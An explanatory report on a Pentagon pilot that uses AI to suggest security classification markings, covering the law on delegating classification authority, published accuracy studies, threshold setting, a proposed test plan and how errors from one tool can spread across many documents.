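The "Damage" statement is a particular problem because it is meant to make an official work out what harm disclosure would do. A model can write a fluent statement for almost any classification level, so the director could sign a reason that nobody considered. She could instead write the damage statements first and let the model criticise them. She could also ask it to argue for the lower level.

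A mistake in a guide spreads to every document that relies on it. The director can correct the faulty line in a minute, but someone then has to find and re-mark all the reports that used it. If the line set the classification too low, some of those reports may already have reached people who shouldn't have them.

### Declassification

A computer can declassify information on a fixed date with almost no judgment. If the guide makes a fact Secret until 1 March 2036, the classification ends on that date unless an authorised official has extended it. Declassification tied to an event takes more judgment. If the classification ends "when the radar leaves service", somebody has to know whether selling the last set to an ally counts.

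An official must decide whether to declassify something early. The order gives this power to the official who classified the information, if they are still in the same position and have the authority, or to that official's successor or supervisor. An agency can also delegate this power to other officials in writing. A tool may find good candidates for release, such as a range that has since appeared in a manufacturer's catalogue, but it can't release them.

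The 25-year deadline for permanently valuable records, however, takes effect without an official's decision. If the Pentagon uses software to look for pages that qualify for an exemption, any page the software misses will be declassified on 31 December without an official having decided that it is safe. The order permits this because it permits declassification with no review at all. The rules therefore restrict software least at a stage where mistakes are among the hardest to undo.

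If the Pentagon put its whole backlog of about 140 million pages through a tool that wrongly cleared one page in 10,000, the tool would wrongly clear 14,000. The department's separate review before public release might catch some of them, but only if it doesn't rely on the same tool.

Withholding too much is also an error. The order forbids agencies to exclude information from automatic declassification solely because of the type of document it appears in, so a tool has to consider the content and can't withhold everything titled "war plan". A safer early use would be to find pages that contain another agency's secrets. The order requires agencies to identify these pages before the deadline and refer them to that agency, and a reader who knows only military programmes can easily overlook a diplomatic source.

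Information is nearly impossible to recover once it is public. To reclassify properly released information, the agency head must personally approve the decision in writing, document by document, and show that reclassification will prevent "significant and demonstrable damage". The information must also be reasonably recoverable without drawing attention to it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this means most of the people who have it are known and the agency can contact them. If the information is on the internet, officials must consider how often people have accessed it and whether anyone has copied it.

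If software released a page without proper authority, the page would legally remain classified. Officials would have to restore its markings where appropriate, even if foreign intelligence services had already downloaded it.

Josh Wallin, the military AI researcher quoted earlier, also told Lawrence that faster declassification may make it easier for an adversary to piece together a secret from separately declassified facts. Under classification by compilation, items that are harmless individually are classified as a group if together they reveal something secret. A reviewer or program that considers one page at a time can judge every page correctly and still release such a group.

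### Could software hold classification authority?

Under the current order, a machine could not hold the authority to classify information, because that authority belongs to individuals who receive it in writing and take regular training. Other provisions also assume that these individuals are people. Agencies must include the handling of classified information in these individuals' performance ratings, and can reprimand them or suspend them without pay for violations. The order also defines an "automated information system" as an assembly of hardware, software or firmware, so its drafters had computers in mind when they gave the authority only to officials.

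The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification* rule for contractors allows only a US government official with written authority to make an original classification decision. A delegation can name a position instead of a person, but creating a position for ACME wouldn't authorize it, because the order uses the position to identify the official who holds it. If the Pentagon disagreed, the Secretary of Defense could ask the Attorney General, who must interpret the order on request.

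The nearest case law concerns agencies that pass their powers to outsiders. The central example is *US Telecom Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2004), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of their networks the established telephone companies had to share with competitors. For some parts, the FCC let state regulators decide for their own markets.

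The court held that this was unlawful. A federal agency can normally let its own subordinates use a power that Congress gave it, unless Congress intended otherwise, but it can't give the power to outsiders without evidence that Congress allowed it. Judge Stephen Williams, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that delegating to outsiders blurs responsibility, which weakens a democratic check on government, and that outsiders may pursue goals that differ from the agency's.

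Software is neither a subordinate nor an outsider. If it only carries out an instruction that an official has fully specified, it is more like a calculator, and she hasn't delegated anything. A private company's language model is harder to describe that way, because the company's engineers chose the training data and decided how cautious the model should be, and those choices may affect which facts become secret. Williams's concerns about responsibility and conflicting goals both apply, even though no outsider decides individual cases.

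The D.C. Circuit also listed legitimate ways for outsiders to help an agency. The agency can make its permission depend on another body's approval if there is a reasonable connection between the two, and it can use outsiders to gather facts or give advice. But it must make the final decision itself and may not "merely rubber-stamp" a decision made by others. It also can't make an unlawful arrangement lawful by claiming vaguely that it has the last word. Under the FCC's scheme, a company that disliked a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC didn't promise to answer by any particular time, or at all.

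An ACME whose entries took effect unless somebody objected would look a lot like that scheme, but one in which the tool recommended a level and the official signed each entry would look like ordinary advice. Similarly, Stephenson (2021), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, thinks the FCC's plan might have been lawful if the states had sent the agency reports and recommendations, even if it had then accepted most or all of them.

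Stephenson teaches law at Harvard and was Williams's clerk when the court decided the case. He admires the opinion but objects that the court doesn't explain how to tell advice from a rubber stamp. The court also had trouble with an earlier case, *Tabor*, in which a federal board licensed pension actuaries who had passed either its own exam or a private society's. The judges in *Tabor* thought the board supervised the whole process, but Stephenson notes that it neither helped design the private exams nor reviewed them directly. If that counts as supervision, an official who approves a tool after seeing some test results might claim to supervise it too.

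*FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2025, also involved a private body that prepares figures for the FCC to approve. The full Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, had struck down the arrangement, but the Supreme Court reversed. The Pentagon could cite the case to support letting software prepare decisions, but the case would help much less if officials stopped making those decisions themselves.

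These cases are only an analogy, because in them Congress had given the power to an agency, whereas original classification authority comes from a presidential order. That order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A lawsuit over who classified the radar's range would therefore face serious obstacles, and the practical limits would come mostly from inside the executive branch. The President could also remove those limits by amending the order, except where a statute such as the Atomic Energy Act applies.

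### Has the official already decided?

There is a good argument on the other side. When the radar's director approves a guide, she decides the classification level of every future sentence that gives the maximum range, and analysts only apply her decision. If she approves a rule and a program applies it, she has arguably decided those cases too.

Older regulations support this reading. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification guides* rule for the office that negotiated Micronesia's political status, approving a guide "constitutes an original classification decision". The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) has the same wording for the White House science office. Both rules implement earlier presidential orders, but the current order gives guides the same role.

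Suppose the director adds a line that makes any detection beyond 280 kilometres Secret. The analyst's sentence about the 290-kilometre detection is now easy to classify. A program that compares the two numbers doesn't need any authority of its own, because the director chose the threshold and can explain the damage that disclosure would cause.

The argument gets weaker as the rule gets vaguer. Say the director approves a rule that makes "anything that would help an enemy attack the radar" Secret. To apply it to the forty-minute restart, someone still has to judge whether the restart time would help an enemy, and how much, which is the same judgment an original decision requires. If a model makes that judgment, the director has approved a way of deciding without making the decision herself.

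The regulations rule out such a line anyway. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a guide to "state precisely the elements of information to be protected". The old Micronesia rule also required specific terms, so that people could readily identify the information. When an official approves a guide, she decides future cases, because people can read in it what she decided.

Unclassified facts may also need to be classified when combined. Suppose three unclassified maintenance notices together show that every radar in a region will be off on the same night. If the director's guide already covers joint outages, classifying the combination is derivative classification. If the combination reveals something new that meets the standards for classification, the regulation requires staff to refer it to an original classification authority. A program can flag the combination, but it can't treat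 the lack of a ruling from the director as a decision.

The wording of the order also counts against a broad version of the argument. Stephenson discusses *Batterton v. Francis*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about unemployment benefits. The law defined unemployment "in accordance with standards prescribed by the Secretary", and the Court let the Secretary leave part of the definition to the states. Stephenson suggests that this phrasing may allow more delegation than a law that requires an agency to make a determination itself. Original classification is closer to the second kind, because the order's test is that the official "determines" that disclosure could cause damage and can describe that damage. Derivative classification, in which people follow standards an official has set, is closer to *Batterton*.

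### Consistency, speed and allies

Hundreds of officials write guides, so two of them can easily treat similar facts differently without knowing it. Williams warned in the opinion that outsiders might not share a federal agency's "national vision and perspective", which Stephenson takes partly as a concern for consistent criteria across the country. Here that concern favours the machine, since one tool could well apply the same criteria more evenly than hundreds of people.

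But the Pentagon can get much of that consistency without delegating any decisions. When the director proposes to make the range Secret, the tool could show her how other officials classified the ranges of similar radars and prompt her to explain any difference. She might have a good reason to depart from the pattern, and nobody would hear it if the tool enforced the pattern itself.

Feinberg's argument is mostly about speed. In its August notice, the Air Force called the manual process "incompatible" with the volume and speed of modern information, according to Lawrence. Speed is a convincing reason to use AI to help people find and apply existing classification decisions, because they repeat those tasks thousands of times. It is a less convincing reason to use AI for original decisions, which are presumably far rarer. Neither the notice nor the memo, as reported, shows how much time original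 decisions take.

In a war, an ally whose aircraft depend on the radar would need to know about a forty-minute outage immediately, and 30 days would be too long to wait for a classification decision. Officials can decide in advance which kinds of outage information commanders may share, and with whom. A program could then apply those decisions in seconds, but only in emergencies that officials had anticipated.

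Wallin thinks automation could reduce the mistakes people make when they label documents. But he worries that coalition partners with weak cybersecurity would receive information faster, so an adversary who couldn't get it from American systems might get it from theirs. This risk remains even when a document is classified at the correct level, so someone still has to decide whether the partner needs the information and can protect it.

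### Harm, the public interest and reasons

The main argument against delegating original classification decisions is that they require predicting harm, and much of the evidence for that prediction is outside the document. Software might eventually have access to more of that evidence than the director does. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Pentagon is already seeking AI tools that use classified intelligence reports to track space and missile threats.

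Access to evidence wouldn't be enough, because there is very little feedback to learn from. If the range stays secret, nobody finds out what disclosing it would have done. If it leaks and nothing happens, the enemy may have missed it or may be waiting to use it. Developers can train a model on past classification decisions, but it will learn what officials chose to protect, including their bad habits. The Pentagon would therefore struggle to show that a model predicts harm better than officials do, although officials lack the same feedback and may not predict harm any better than a model.

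Some decisions require weighing competing interests rather than making a prediction. The order presumes that information which still meets the classification standards needs protection, but allows an exception when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. The agency head or the senior official in charge of the agency's classification programme decides such cases "as an exercise of discretion". Suppose a classified test result shows that a radar protecting a city doesn't work. Publishing it would help an enemy but might also force the government to fix the radar. A tool can set out the considerations on each side, but the order leaves the choice to an official whom the President and Congress can hold to account.

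The director must also defend classifying the radar's range as Secret in writing if a colleague challenges it. The colleague can then test her answer by asking whether the brochure has already revealed the figure, or whether an enemy would really change its flight plans. A language model can answer these questions too, but it might defend a Confidential classification just as fluently if asked. Its answer is a useful argument to check, but poor evidence of why the range was classified as Secret.

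Supporters of delegation can reply that accuracy matters more than who decides. The FCC argued similarly that state regulators knew their local markets better. Stephenson points out that the court gave this argument no weight, even though expertise usually matters a great deal in administrative law. He concedes that decisions may be less accurate as a result, but thinks this may be worth accepting to stop agencies from outsourcing their responsibilities. By the same reasoning, proof that ACME predicts harm better than the director would be a good argument for amending the order. Until a president amends it, the director would still have to make the decision, and she could use ACME's prediction as evidence.

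## Testing whether the tool classifies correctly

Somebody has to measure how often ACME's suggestions are right before officials rely on them. The public accounts of the pilot don't give an error rate. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon will expand ACME if the pilot meets its goals, but its report doesn't mention an accuracy target.

For now, the evidence comes from experiments on old declassified or leaked documents, and from a State Department programme that has used machine learning on real classified cables since 2023. Many reported accuracies are around 90% or higher. Some are less impressive than they look, because most of the documents needed no protection or because the text contained the answer.

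### The Lincoln Laboratory study

The trial closest to what ACME does is Gelbard and Hamilton's *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, published in September 2025. They trained software to predict the classification level that officials had originally given to old government documents. The study comes from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. The Air Force, which built ACME, sponsored the work through its AI Accelerator.

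They compared older statistical methods with transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The best was DeBERTa, a fairly small transformer that they trained to choose a classification level rather than write text. It correctly identified over 70% of the Top Secret documents and had a macro F1 of 0.75. The older methods had similar overall accuracy but missed more of the Top Secret documents.

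Recall is the share of the documents that truly belong to a level which the tool assigns to it. If 100 documents are Top Secret and the tool marks 70 of them Top Secret, its recall for that level is 70%. A tool could reach 100% by marking everything Top Secret, so researchers also measure precision, the share of the tool's Top Secret markings that are right. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

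Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. For example, scores of 0.81 for Unclassified, 0.81 for Secret and 0.63 for Top Secret would give a macro F1 of 0.75. Neither recall nor F1 measures how serious a mistake is. Marking a Top Secret document Unclassified counts as one miss, the same as marking it Secret.

The study used a small dataset of 2,450 declassified documents on American policy towards Afghanistan, China and the Philippines. In *DISC* (2024), Bass, Albanese and Zampieri describe how they assembled it. Only 146 of the documents are Top Secret, and 132 of those come from the China collection. A model could therefore do quite well by learning that documents about China are more often Top Secret, which wouldn't help it classify information about a radar.

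With so few examples, the recall figure is also imprecise. If Gelbard and Hamilton kept a fifth of the documents for testing, a common choice, the test set had only about 29 Top Secret documents. Finding 20 of 29 gives a recall of 69%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 83%. Even if they tested the model on all 146 Top Secret documents in turn, the interval would be about 62% to 77%.

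Many of the documents are also poor scans. On one page, the software that converts images to text turned "American hostages" into "Americen +iostages". Bass and colleagues had a large language model repair the text. They present this page as an error-free result, but the repair introduced a mistake that a reader would have no reason to suspect. The page describes how Israel sold American weapons to Iran in 1985. In the garbled version, the United States evidently sells the replacements to Israel, but the model changed the buyer to Iran.

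*SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large* (Sariçiçek and Dener, 2026) describes an earlier trial on more than 30,000 historical NATO documents, in which the best model reached 80% accuracy and scanning errors did not make it less effective. A model can probably still recognise a document's subject when some words are garbled, but if the secret is a single number, one wrong digit may be enough to make the model miss it.

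### Answers left in the text

Old classified documents often contain text that reveals their classification. A paragraph may begin with "(S)" for Secret, or a sentence may mention that the document is classified. Gelbard and Hamilton list these leftover markings among the problems they had to deal with. A model that relies on them will do very well on old files but badly on a new draft, which has no markings yet.

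Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, tested a simple model that weighs individual words on American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. Its accuracy was 99.0% on the raw cables and 86.26% on a cleaned set, from which they had removed paragraph letters, sentences that stated the classification, and standard distribution notices. These removals may not explain the whole drop, because the cleaned set is also a smaller sample with nearly equal numbers of sensitive and non-sensitive cables.

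The paper's best model, BERT, was 89.14% accurate on the cleaned set and missed about 13% of the sensitive cables. It only had to sort cables into two groups. The sensitive group included cables marked "Limited Official Use", which isn't one of today's three classification levels, but had no Top Secret cables.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016), an older study, reached similar figures. It used nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s and identified 90% of the classified ones with fewer than 11% false positives. Cables about international negotiations, military operations and high-level communications were more likely to be classified. Those patterns may help a reviewer decide which cables to read first, but they don't show whether a particular sentence reveals a secret.

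### The State Department's cables

In March 2023 the State Department began using machine learning to help review its diplomatic cables from 1998. Jeffery Charlston, who heads the division that does the reviews, described it in an article for the American Historical Association (2023) as the first such use in an American declassification programme. The task is narrower than ACME's, because the department decides which cables to exempt from automatic declassification as they approach the 25-year deadline and doesn't assign new classification levels.

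Data scientists trained a model on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it against reviewers' decisions about 78,023 cables from 1997. The model gives each cable a score from 0 to 1. The department treated a score below 0.01 as a confident "declassify" and a score above 0.90 as a confident "exempt", and left the rest to people.

The table uses results from the State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023). The approximate figures are based on the department's statement that 3.47% of the cables were truly exempt.

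| Model's answer | Cables | Reviewers had declassified | Reviewers had exempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declassify | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 |
| Unsure | 28,433 | about 26,790 | about 1,640 |
| Exempt | 883 | 164 | 719 |
| All cables | 78,023 | about 75,320 | about 2,710 |

Charlston wrote that the software made correct declassification decisions 99.29% of the time. That is true of the cables it chose to declassify, but most cables could be declassified anyway. Of the roughly 2,710 cables that reviewers had exempted from declassification, the software wrongly cleared 346, or about 13%.

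The department also compared the model's overall accuracy of 98.97% with a baseline of 96.53%, the accuracy of declassifying everything. But the baseline includes the cables that the model could not classify confidently, while the model's figure leaves them out. On the cables the model did classify, declassifying everything would have been 97.85% accurate. The model is still more accurate than that, but by 1.12 percentage points instead of 2.44.

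The live review of 1998 cables gives better evidence, because reviewers checked the model's answers on new material. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model made high-confidence decisions on 61% of the 121,536 cables. Reviewers checked 1,587 of the cables it marked for declassification and agreed with 99.9% of those decisions. After retraining, only 8% of the cables had low-confidence results, and reviewers agreed with the model on 99.5% of a second sample of 2,037.

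The department accepted the model's answer for 80% of the cables, or about 97,000. If the second sample is representative, reviewers would have withheld roughly 500 of those. They might have found more if they hadn't known the model's answers. Charlston describes the reviewers as "confirming" the model's results, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough, which researchers call automation bias.

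The programme saves a lot of work. Charlston wrote that the model reproduced a year's work in 20 minutes of computing. Federal News Network reported that it cost about $400,000 to develop and train. By June 2024 it had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024).

ACME's job is harder than that of the department's model. Cables have a uniform format, and the department had years of reviewers' decisions to train its model on. Its pilot covered Confidential and Secret records but not Top Secret ones. The model also handled other agencies' secrets poorly, and Pentagon files are full of them. An exercise report written last week may contain facts that nobody has ruled on, and most of its secrets won't have had 25 years to become less sensitive.

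### Can a language model apply a written guide?

All of these models learned from past decisions. An analyst instead reads the guide and decides whether a line in it covers the sentence. Gelbard and Hamilton suggest that future software could do this too, by finding the relevant guidance and giving it to the model along with the document. The director could then change a line in the guide without anyone having to retrain the model.

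The Pentagon's declassification project at the University of Maryland tried something similar before 2025. Its developers linked each exemption in a declassification guide to its own model, so that reviewers could see which rule a passage had triggered. In the demonstration, one rule searched for Agent Orange or napalm, and another for references to neutral countries in the Vietnam War. The developers thought simple keyword rules could run automatically but other exemptions would always need a person. Federal News Network reported that J.D. Smith, at a meeting of the Public Interest Declassification Board, said the "big breakthrough" was matching rules to models that understand context. But the slides the board published contain no error rates.

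The U.S. Army's *Army Declassification Modernization* (2025) asked companies for "high accuracy" without setting a figure. It didn't ask them for their error rates either, although it asked detailed questions about software licences and virtual machines.

The nearest published test of language models applying written rules is in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026). Dobrovolskyi gave models a list of seven categories, including medical records, passwords and confidential material, instead of an official guide, and asked them to sort 1,000 invented documents. Commercial models, including GPT-5, got 75.4% to 79.9% right. A smaller model that he had trained for the task got 95.0%.

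The commercial models had no special training for the task and all received the same prompt, so better instructions might have helped them. The trained model may have had an unfair advantage, since about half of its training examples were also synthetic. It correctly classified 93.8% of another 500 documents. Most of these came from real sources, but none were in the confidential category, so the test provides very little evidence about military secrets. The models also only had to recognise that a document was confidential, not choose between Secret and Top Secret.

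Sariçiçek and Dener's results look worse for large language models. They removed the markings from 24,706 historical diplomatic records and sorted them into four levels. Their own version of DeBERTa was 92.11% accurate. Three open language models did much worse, and their best result was 64.48%, on a separate set of leaked cables.

The experiment doesn't show that the gap is "structural", as Sariçiçek and Dener call it. They used small models from 2024, trained them with a method that adjusts only a small part of each model, and asked them to reproduce past labels without a guide. A current model given the right guide has a different task. It might easily apply a rule about detections beyond 280 kilometres to a detection at 290, even if it is poor at predicting how a diplomat in 1975 would have marked a telegram. That needs testing on real guides.

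### When secrets are rare

A tool with the Lincoln study's recall would have trouble in an ordinary office, because very few documents there are Top Secret. Take a million documents, of which 2% are truly Top Secret. The tool finds 70% of those and wrongly marks 1% of the others Top Secret. (Only the 70% comes from the study.)

| | Truly Top Secret | Not Top Secret | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
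| Tool marks it Top Secret | 14,000 | 9,800 | 23,800 |
| Tool gives it a lower level | 6,000 | 970,200 | 976,200 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The tool misses 6,000 Top Secret documents, and 41% of its Top Secret markings are wrong. Its overall accuracy is still 98.4%, but only 2% of the documents are Top Secret, so a program that never marked anything Top Secret would be 98% accurate.

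The tool raises false alarms on only 1% of the documents that aren't Top Secret, but this is still a problem because the office has 49 times as many of those as Top Secret ones. In DISC, 6% of the documents are Top Secret. At that share, only 18% of the tool's Top Secret markings would be wrong, so a test on DISC would make the tool look much better than it would be in the office. To get the share of wrong Top Secret markings down to 10% in the office, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.16%.

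They could also set the tool to mark documents Top Secret more readily, so that it misses fewer of them. Suppose this raises its recall to 95% but its false-alarm rate to 10%. It now misses only 1,000 Top Secret documents, but it wrongly marks 98,000 others as Top Secret, and 84% of its Top Secret markings are wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed secret is than a false alarm.

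### Choosing a threshold

Most of these tools can give a probability, or at least a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold for recommending protection. Let *p* be the probability that a passage needs protection. Let O be the harm from over-protection (protecting a passage that doesn't need it) and U the harm from under-protection (failing to protect one that does).

Protecting the passage is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the average cost is (1 − *p*) × O. Leaving it unprotected has an average cost of *p* × U. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice when

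*p* × U > (1 − *p*) × O,

which rearranges to

*p* > O / (O + U).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for recommending protection is a 50% chance that the passage is harmful. If under-protection is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. The tool would then recommend protecting a passage that had a 98% chance of being harmless.

This conflicts with the rule that officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to. Almost anyone would have significant doubt about the need to classify a passage that is 98% likely to be harmless. The order would therefore require the radar's director to leave it unclassified, but under the cost formula she would classify it. If she read the doubt rule as requiring her to be, say, 80% sure that classification was needed, the formula would imply that over-protection does four times as much harm as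 under-protection. Few security officers would agree, and practice has tended to favor over-protection. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, the chair of the Public Interest Declassification Board summed up the intelligence agencies' habit since the 1940s as "when in doubt, classify".

The two approaches can sometimes be reconciled. The order requires only that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage. If there is a 2% chance that an enemy would use a fact to shoot down an aircraft, the director might reasonably conclude that the fact meets this test, and so have no significant doubt about the need to protect it. But this works only when the uncertainty is about what an enemy would do. If the tool's uncertainty is about whether a sentence reveals the maximum range, the severity of the harm from disclosing the range doesn't make the sentence any more likely to reveal it.

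The tool can also refer the decision to a person. If a review costs R and the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile when *p* is between R / U and 1 − R / O. This gives two thresholds, like the State Department's 0.01 and 0.90.

If the department's scores were true probabilities, those thresholds would imply that wrongly releasing a cable is as bad as having to do 100 reviews, and wrongly withholding one is as bad as having to do 10. Assuming a review takes two minutes, the harm from a wrongly released cable would be equal to losing just over three hours of a reviewer's time. That seems far too low for a secret that still matters, though many 25-year-old cables would do little harm if released.

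The scores aren't true probabilities, however. If they were, at least 90% of the cables scoring above 0.90 would have been exempt, but only 81% were. In its slides, the department explains the thresholds as a balance between accuracy and labour saved, so it may never have tried to estimate the harm a mistaken release would do.

Whoever sets the thresholds makes that judgement, even if they think they are only adjusting software. Officials should therefore set them, rather than leaving the choice to the company that builds the tool, and publish their reasons where they can. One setting won't suit everything, because missing a sentence about how to jam the radar could leave a region without air defence, while missing one about last year's spare parts might do almost no harm.

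### Past markings are a poor answer key

In nearly all of these trials on real documents, an answer counts as correct if it matches a person's earlier decision. If that person was wrong, the tool gets credit for repeating the mistake. For example, if 200 of 1,000 documents marked Secret should have been Unclassified, a tool that marks all 1,000 Secret scores 100%, while one that classifies every document correctly scores 80%.

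Researchers can't fix this just by looking at the disagreements. Bass and colleagues found that BERT had labelled a sentence about Taiwan's air defences as classified, although the archive listed it as unclassified. They concluded that the human label was wrong, because military capabilities are considered classified and a later leak covered the same subject. But the sentence reads like a catalogue summary, and a report on Taiwan's air defences could rely entirely on public sources. To settle the question, somebody would have to find out what the report revealed and whether that information was already public when the report was written.

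In the State Department's second check of the 1998 cables, reviewers agreed with only 58.1% of the model's exemptions, although the team had expected 85%. Stehle and colleagues found that people had misinterpreted the declassification guidance, a problem that could have been mistaken for a fault in the model because it lowered the agreement rate. They fixed it by explaining the policy again.

Declassified documents also contain few of the secrets that matter most today, because the government has already agreed to release them. Officials marked them under older rules, and the label usually covers a whole document, whereas writers must now mark each portion. A tool can learn from such a label that a report is Secret without learning which paragraph makes it so. Bass and colleagues point out that classification by compilation can give a document a higher level than any single paragraph in it.

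A panel of independent experts would provide a better answer key. Each expert would read the passage and the guide, then write down a classification level and a reason, without seeing the original marking, the tool's answer or the other experts' answers. For a derivative marking, the panel can ask the official who approved the guide what an unclear line was meant to cover. An original decision may have no right answer, so the panel can only show whether qualified people would reach the same conclusion and whether their reasons are good.

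The experts' agreement also needs careful measurement. Imagine that two of them read 1,000 documents and each marks 20 Top Secret. They choose the same five, and each chooses another 15 that the other doesn't. They agree on 97% of the documents, which sounds excellent, but two people who each picked 20 at random would agree on about 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

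The experts' agreement score here is about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the experts disagree that much, the guide probably needs rewriting before anyone can fairly test a tool against it. In 2016, Souza and colleagues called for research on how consistently officials identify classified material.

If all the members of a panel have spent their careers protecting secrets, they may agree with each other and still classify too much information. At least one member should know what is already public about the subject, and another should come from a unit or allied force that needs the information.

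### How many decisions to check

Suppose the panel checks 3,000 of the tool's decisions, chosen at random, and finds no errors. The tool could still make one error in every 1,000 decisions. At that rate, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 decisions is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The panel can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. When a check finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of decisions checked.

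An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 140,000 errors across the Pentagon's paper backlog. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the panel would have to check 30,000 decisions and find no errors. If three experts each spent ten minutes on every decision, the check would take 15,000 hours, or about seven and a half staff-years.

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find secrets the tool missed. If 2% of documents are Top Secret, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 60 of them. Even if the tool finds all 60, it could still be missing 5% of Top Secret documents in general. The panel needs a separate sample with many more Top Secret documents, and must weight the results to match the mix of documents in an ordinary office.

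The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they often won't be. If the tool misreads one line of the radar guide, it may get every sentence about the radar wrong. A sample of 3,000 decisions that includes nothing about the radar would miss the problem, so the sample should cover as many guides as possible.

### A test plan for the pilot

A useful test could start before the April 2027 deadline for deploying ACME and continue after it, as long as nobody acts on the tool's answers until the tool has passed the test.

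1. **Set the pass marks first.** Officials decide what each kind of mistake costs and what error rates they will accept, before they see any results. They do this separately for searching guides, suggesting markings and finding pages to declassify. The Air Force built ACME and runs the pilot, so another organisation should hold the test documents and keep them from the developers.

2. **Collect realistic documents.** These include recent reports, emails, slides and poor scans from all the services, with some from programmes that the developers didn't use for training. Some must come from unclassified networks, to catch secrets that somebody marked too low. Staff remove every marking, including paragraph letters and clues in file names, and keep a copy with the markings to see how much the tool relies on them.

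3. **Have the panel decide the answers.** The experts judge each portion and the document as a whole. They record real disagreements instead of forcing a majority answer, and the guide's owner clarifies any line that caused one.

4. **Add difficult cases in pairs.** One version of a sentence says that the radar detected a target at 290 kilometres, and the other says 150. If the guide makes detections beyond 280 Secret, the tool should give different answers. Another pair could describe three maintenance notices separately and then together. For the forty-minute restart, which the guide doesn't cover, the right answer is to refer the question to the director.

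5. **Compare the tool with people.** Analysts mark some documents alone and others with the tool's help, with the documents assigned at random. The tool also marks all of them by itself, and so does a simple keyword search. This gives the Pentagon the human error rate that it hasn't published. A few of the suggestions that analysts see should be deliberately wrong, to measure how often they notice.

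6. **Test enough of the rare cases.** To show with 95% confidence that the tool misses fewer than 1% of Top Secret portions, the panel needs about 300 of them with no misses, or about 475 if there is one. These numbers are manageable. If officials want a limit of 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 Top Secret portions, and they should find out early whether they can get them.

7. **Report results that people can use.** For each level, the testers give the share of secrets missed, the share of markings that are wrong and the number of decisions left to people, with a margin of error. They count a Top Secret portion marked Unclassified separately from one marked Secret. They also check whether passages with a score of 0.9 really need protection nine times out of ten, and whether the results are much worse for some guides than for others.

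8. **Run it in the background.** For several months, ACME records what it would have suggested while analysts work as usual without seeing it. The panel reviews a sample of the disagreements and a sample of the cases where both gave the same answer, since both may be wrong. If the tool passes, analysts start to see its suggestions on a network where every reader is cleared for Top Secret. Whenever the developers change the model or an official changes a guide, the testers repeat the relevant parts on documents the tool hasn't seen.

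## How errors spread, and how the tool could be manipulated

Even a tool that passes these tests will make some mistakes. People make them too, but theirs are mostly scattered. One analyst may misread a line that his colleagues read correctly. But a wrong database entry or a faulty model update can put the same mistake into every document the tool handles.

### Scattered errors and repeated ones

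Suppose 500 reports mention the invented radar's maximum range, which is Secret. In one office, analysts mark the reports independently, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly marking the range Unclassified. In another, a tool applies its database perfectly, but the database has a 2% chance of listing the wrong level for the range. The last row of the table assumes that each wrongly marked report has a 1% chance of reaching an enemy.

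| | Analysts | Tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of wrong reports | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one report is wrong | Over 99.99% | 2% |
| Chance that all 500 are wrong | Practically zero | 2% |
| Chance that an enemy learns the range | 9.5% | 2% |

The tool is safer than 500 independent analysts for protecting a single secret. An enemy needs only one wrongly classified report to learn the secret, and the analysts will almost certainly get at least one wrong.

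With over-classification, the analysts' mistakes do less harm than the tool's. If the range should be Unclassified and the analysts wrongly mark 10 reports Secret, an ally who needs the figure can get it from the other 490. With the tool, there is a 2% chance that the ally can't get it from any of them. The analysts' mistakes are also easier to find, because sooner or later someone will notice that two reports mark the same number differently and ask why.

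An error is most dangerous when it affects many secrets at once. If each of 1,000 secret facts in a database has a separate 2% chance of being wrongly exposed, about 20 will be. If a model update instead has a 2% chance of exposing all of them, the average is still 20, but usually none are exposed and occasionally all 1,000 are. An enemy who learned the range, location and weaknesses of every radar could plan an attack that 20 unrelated facts wouldn't allow.

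Changing the model could have a similarly wide effect. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. The Pentagon hasn't said which models ACME uses, so the move may not affect it. But if ACME changed models that quickly, the new one might interpret hundreds of guides a little differently, even if no one had edited them.

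### Following one wrong line

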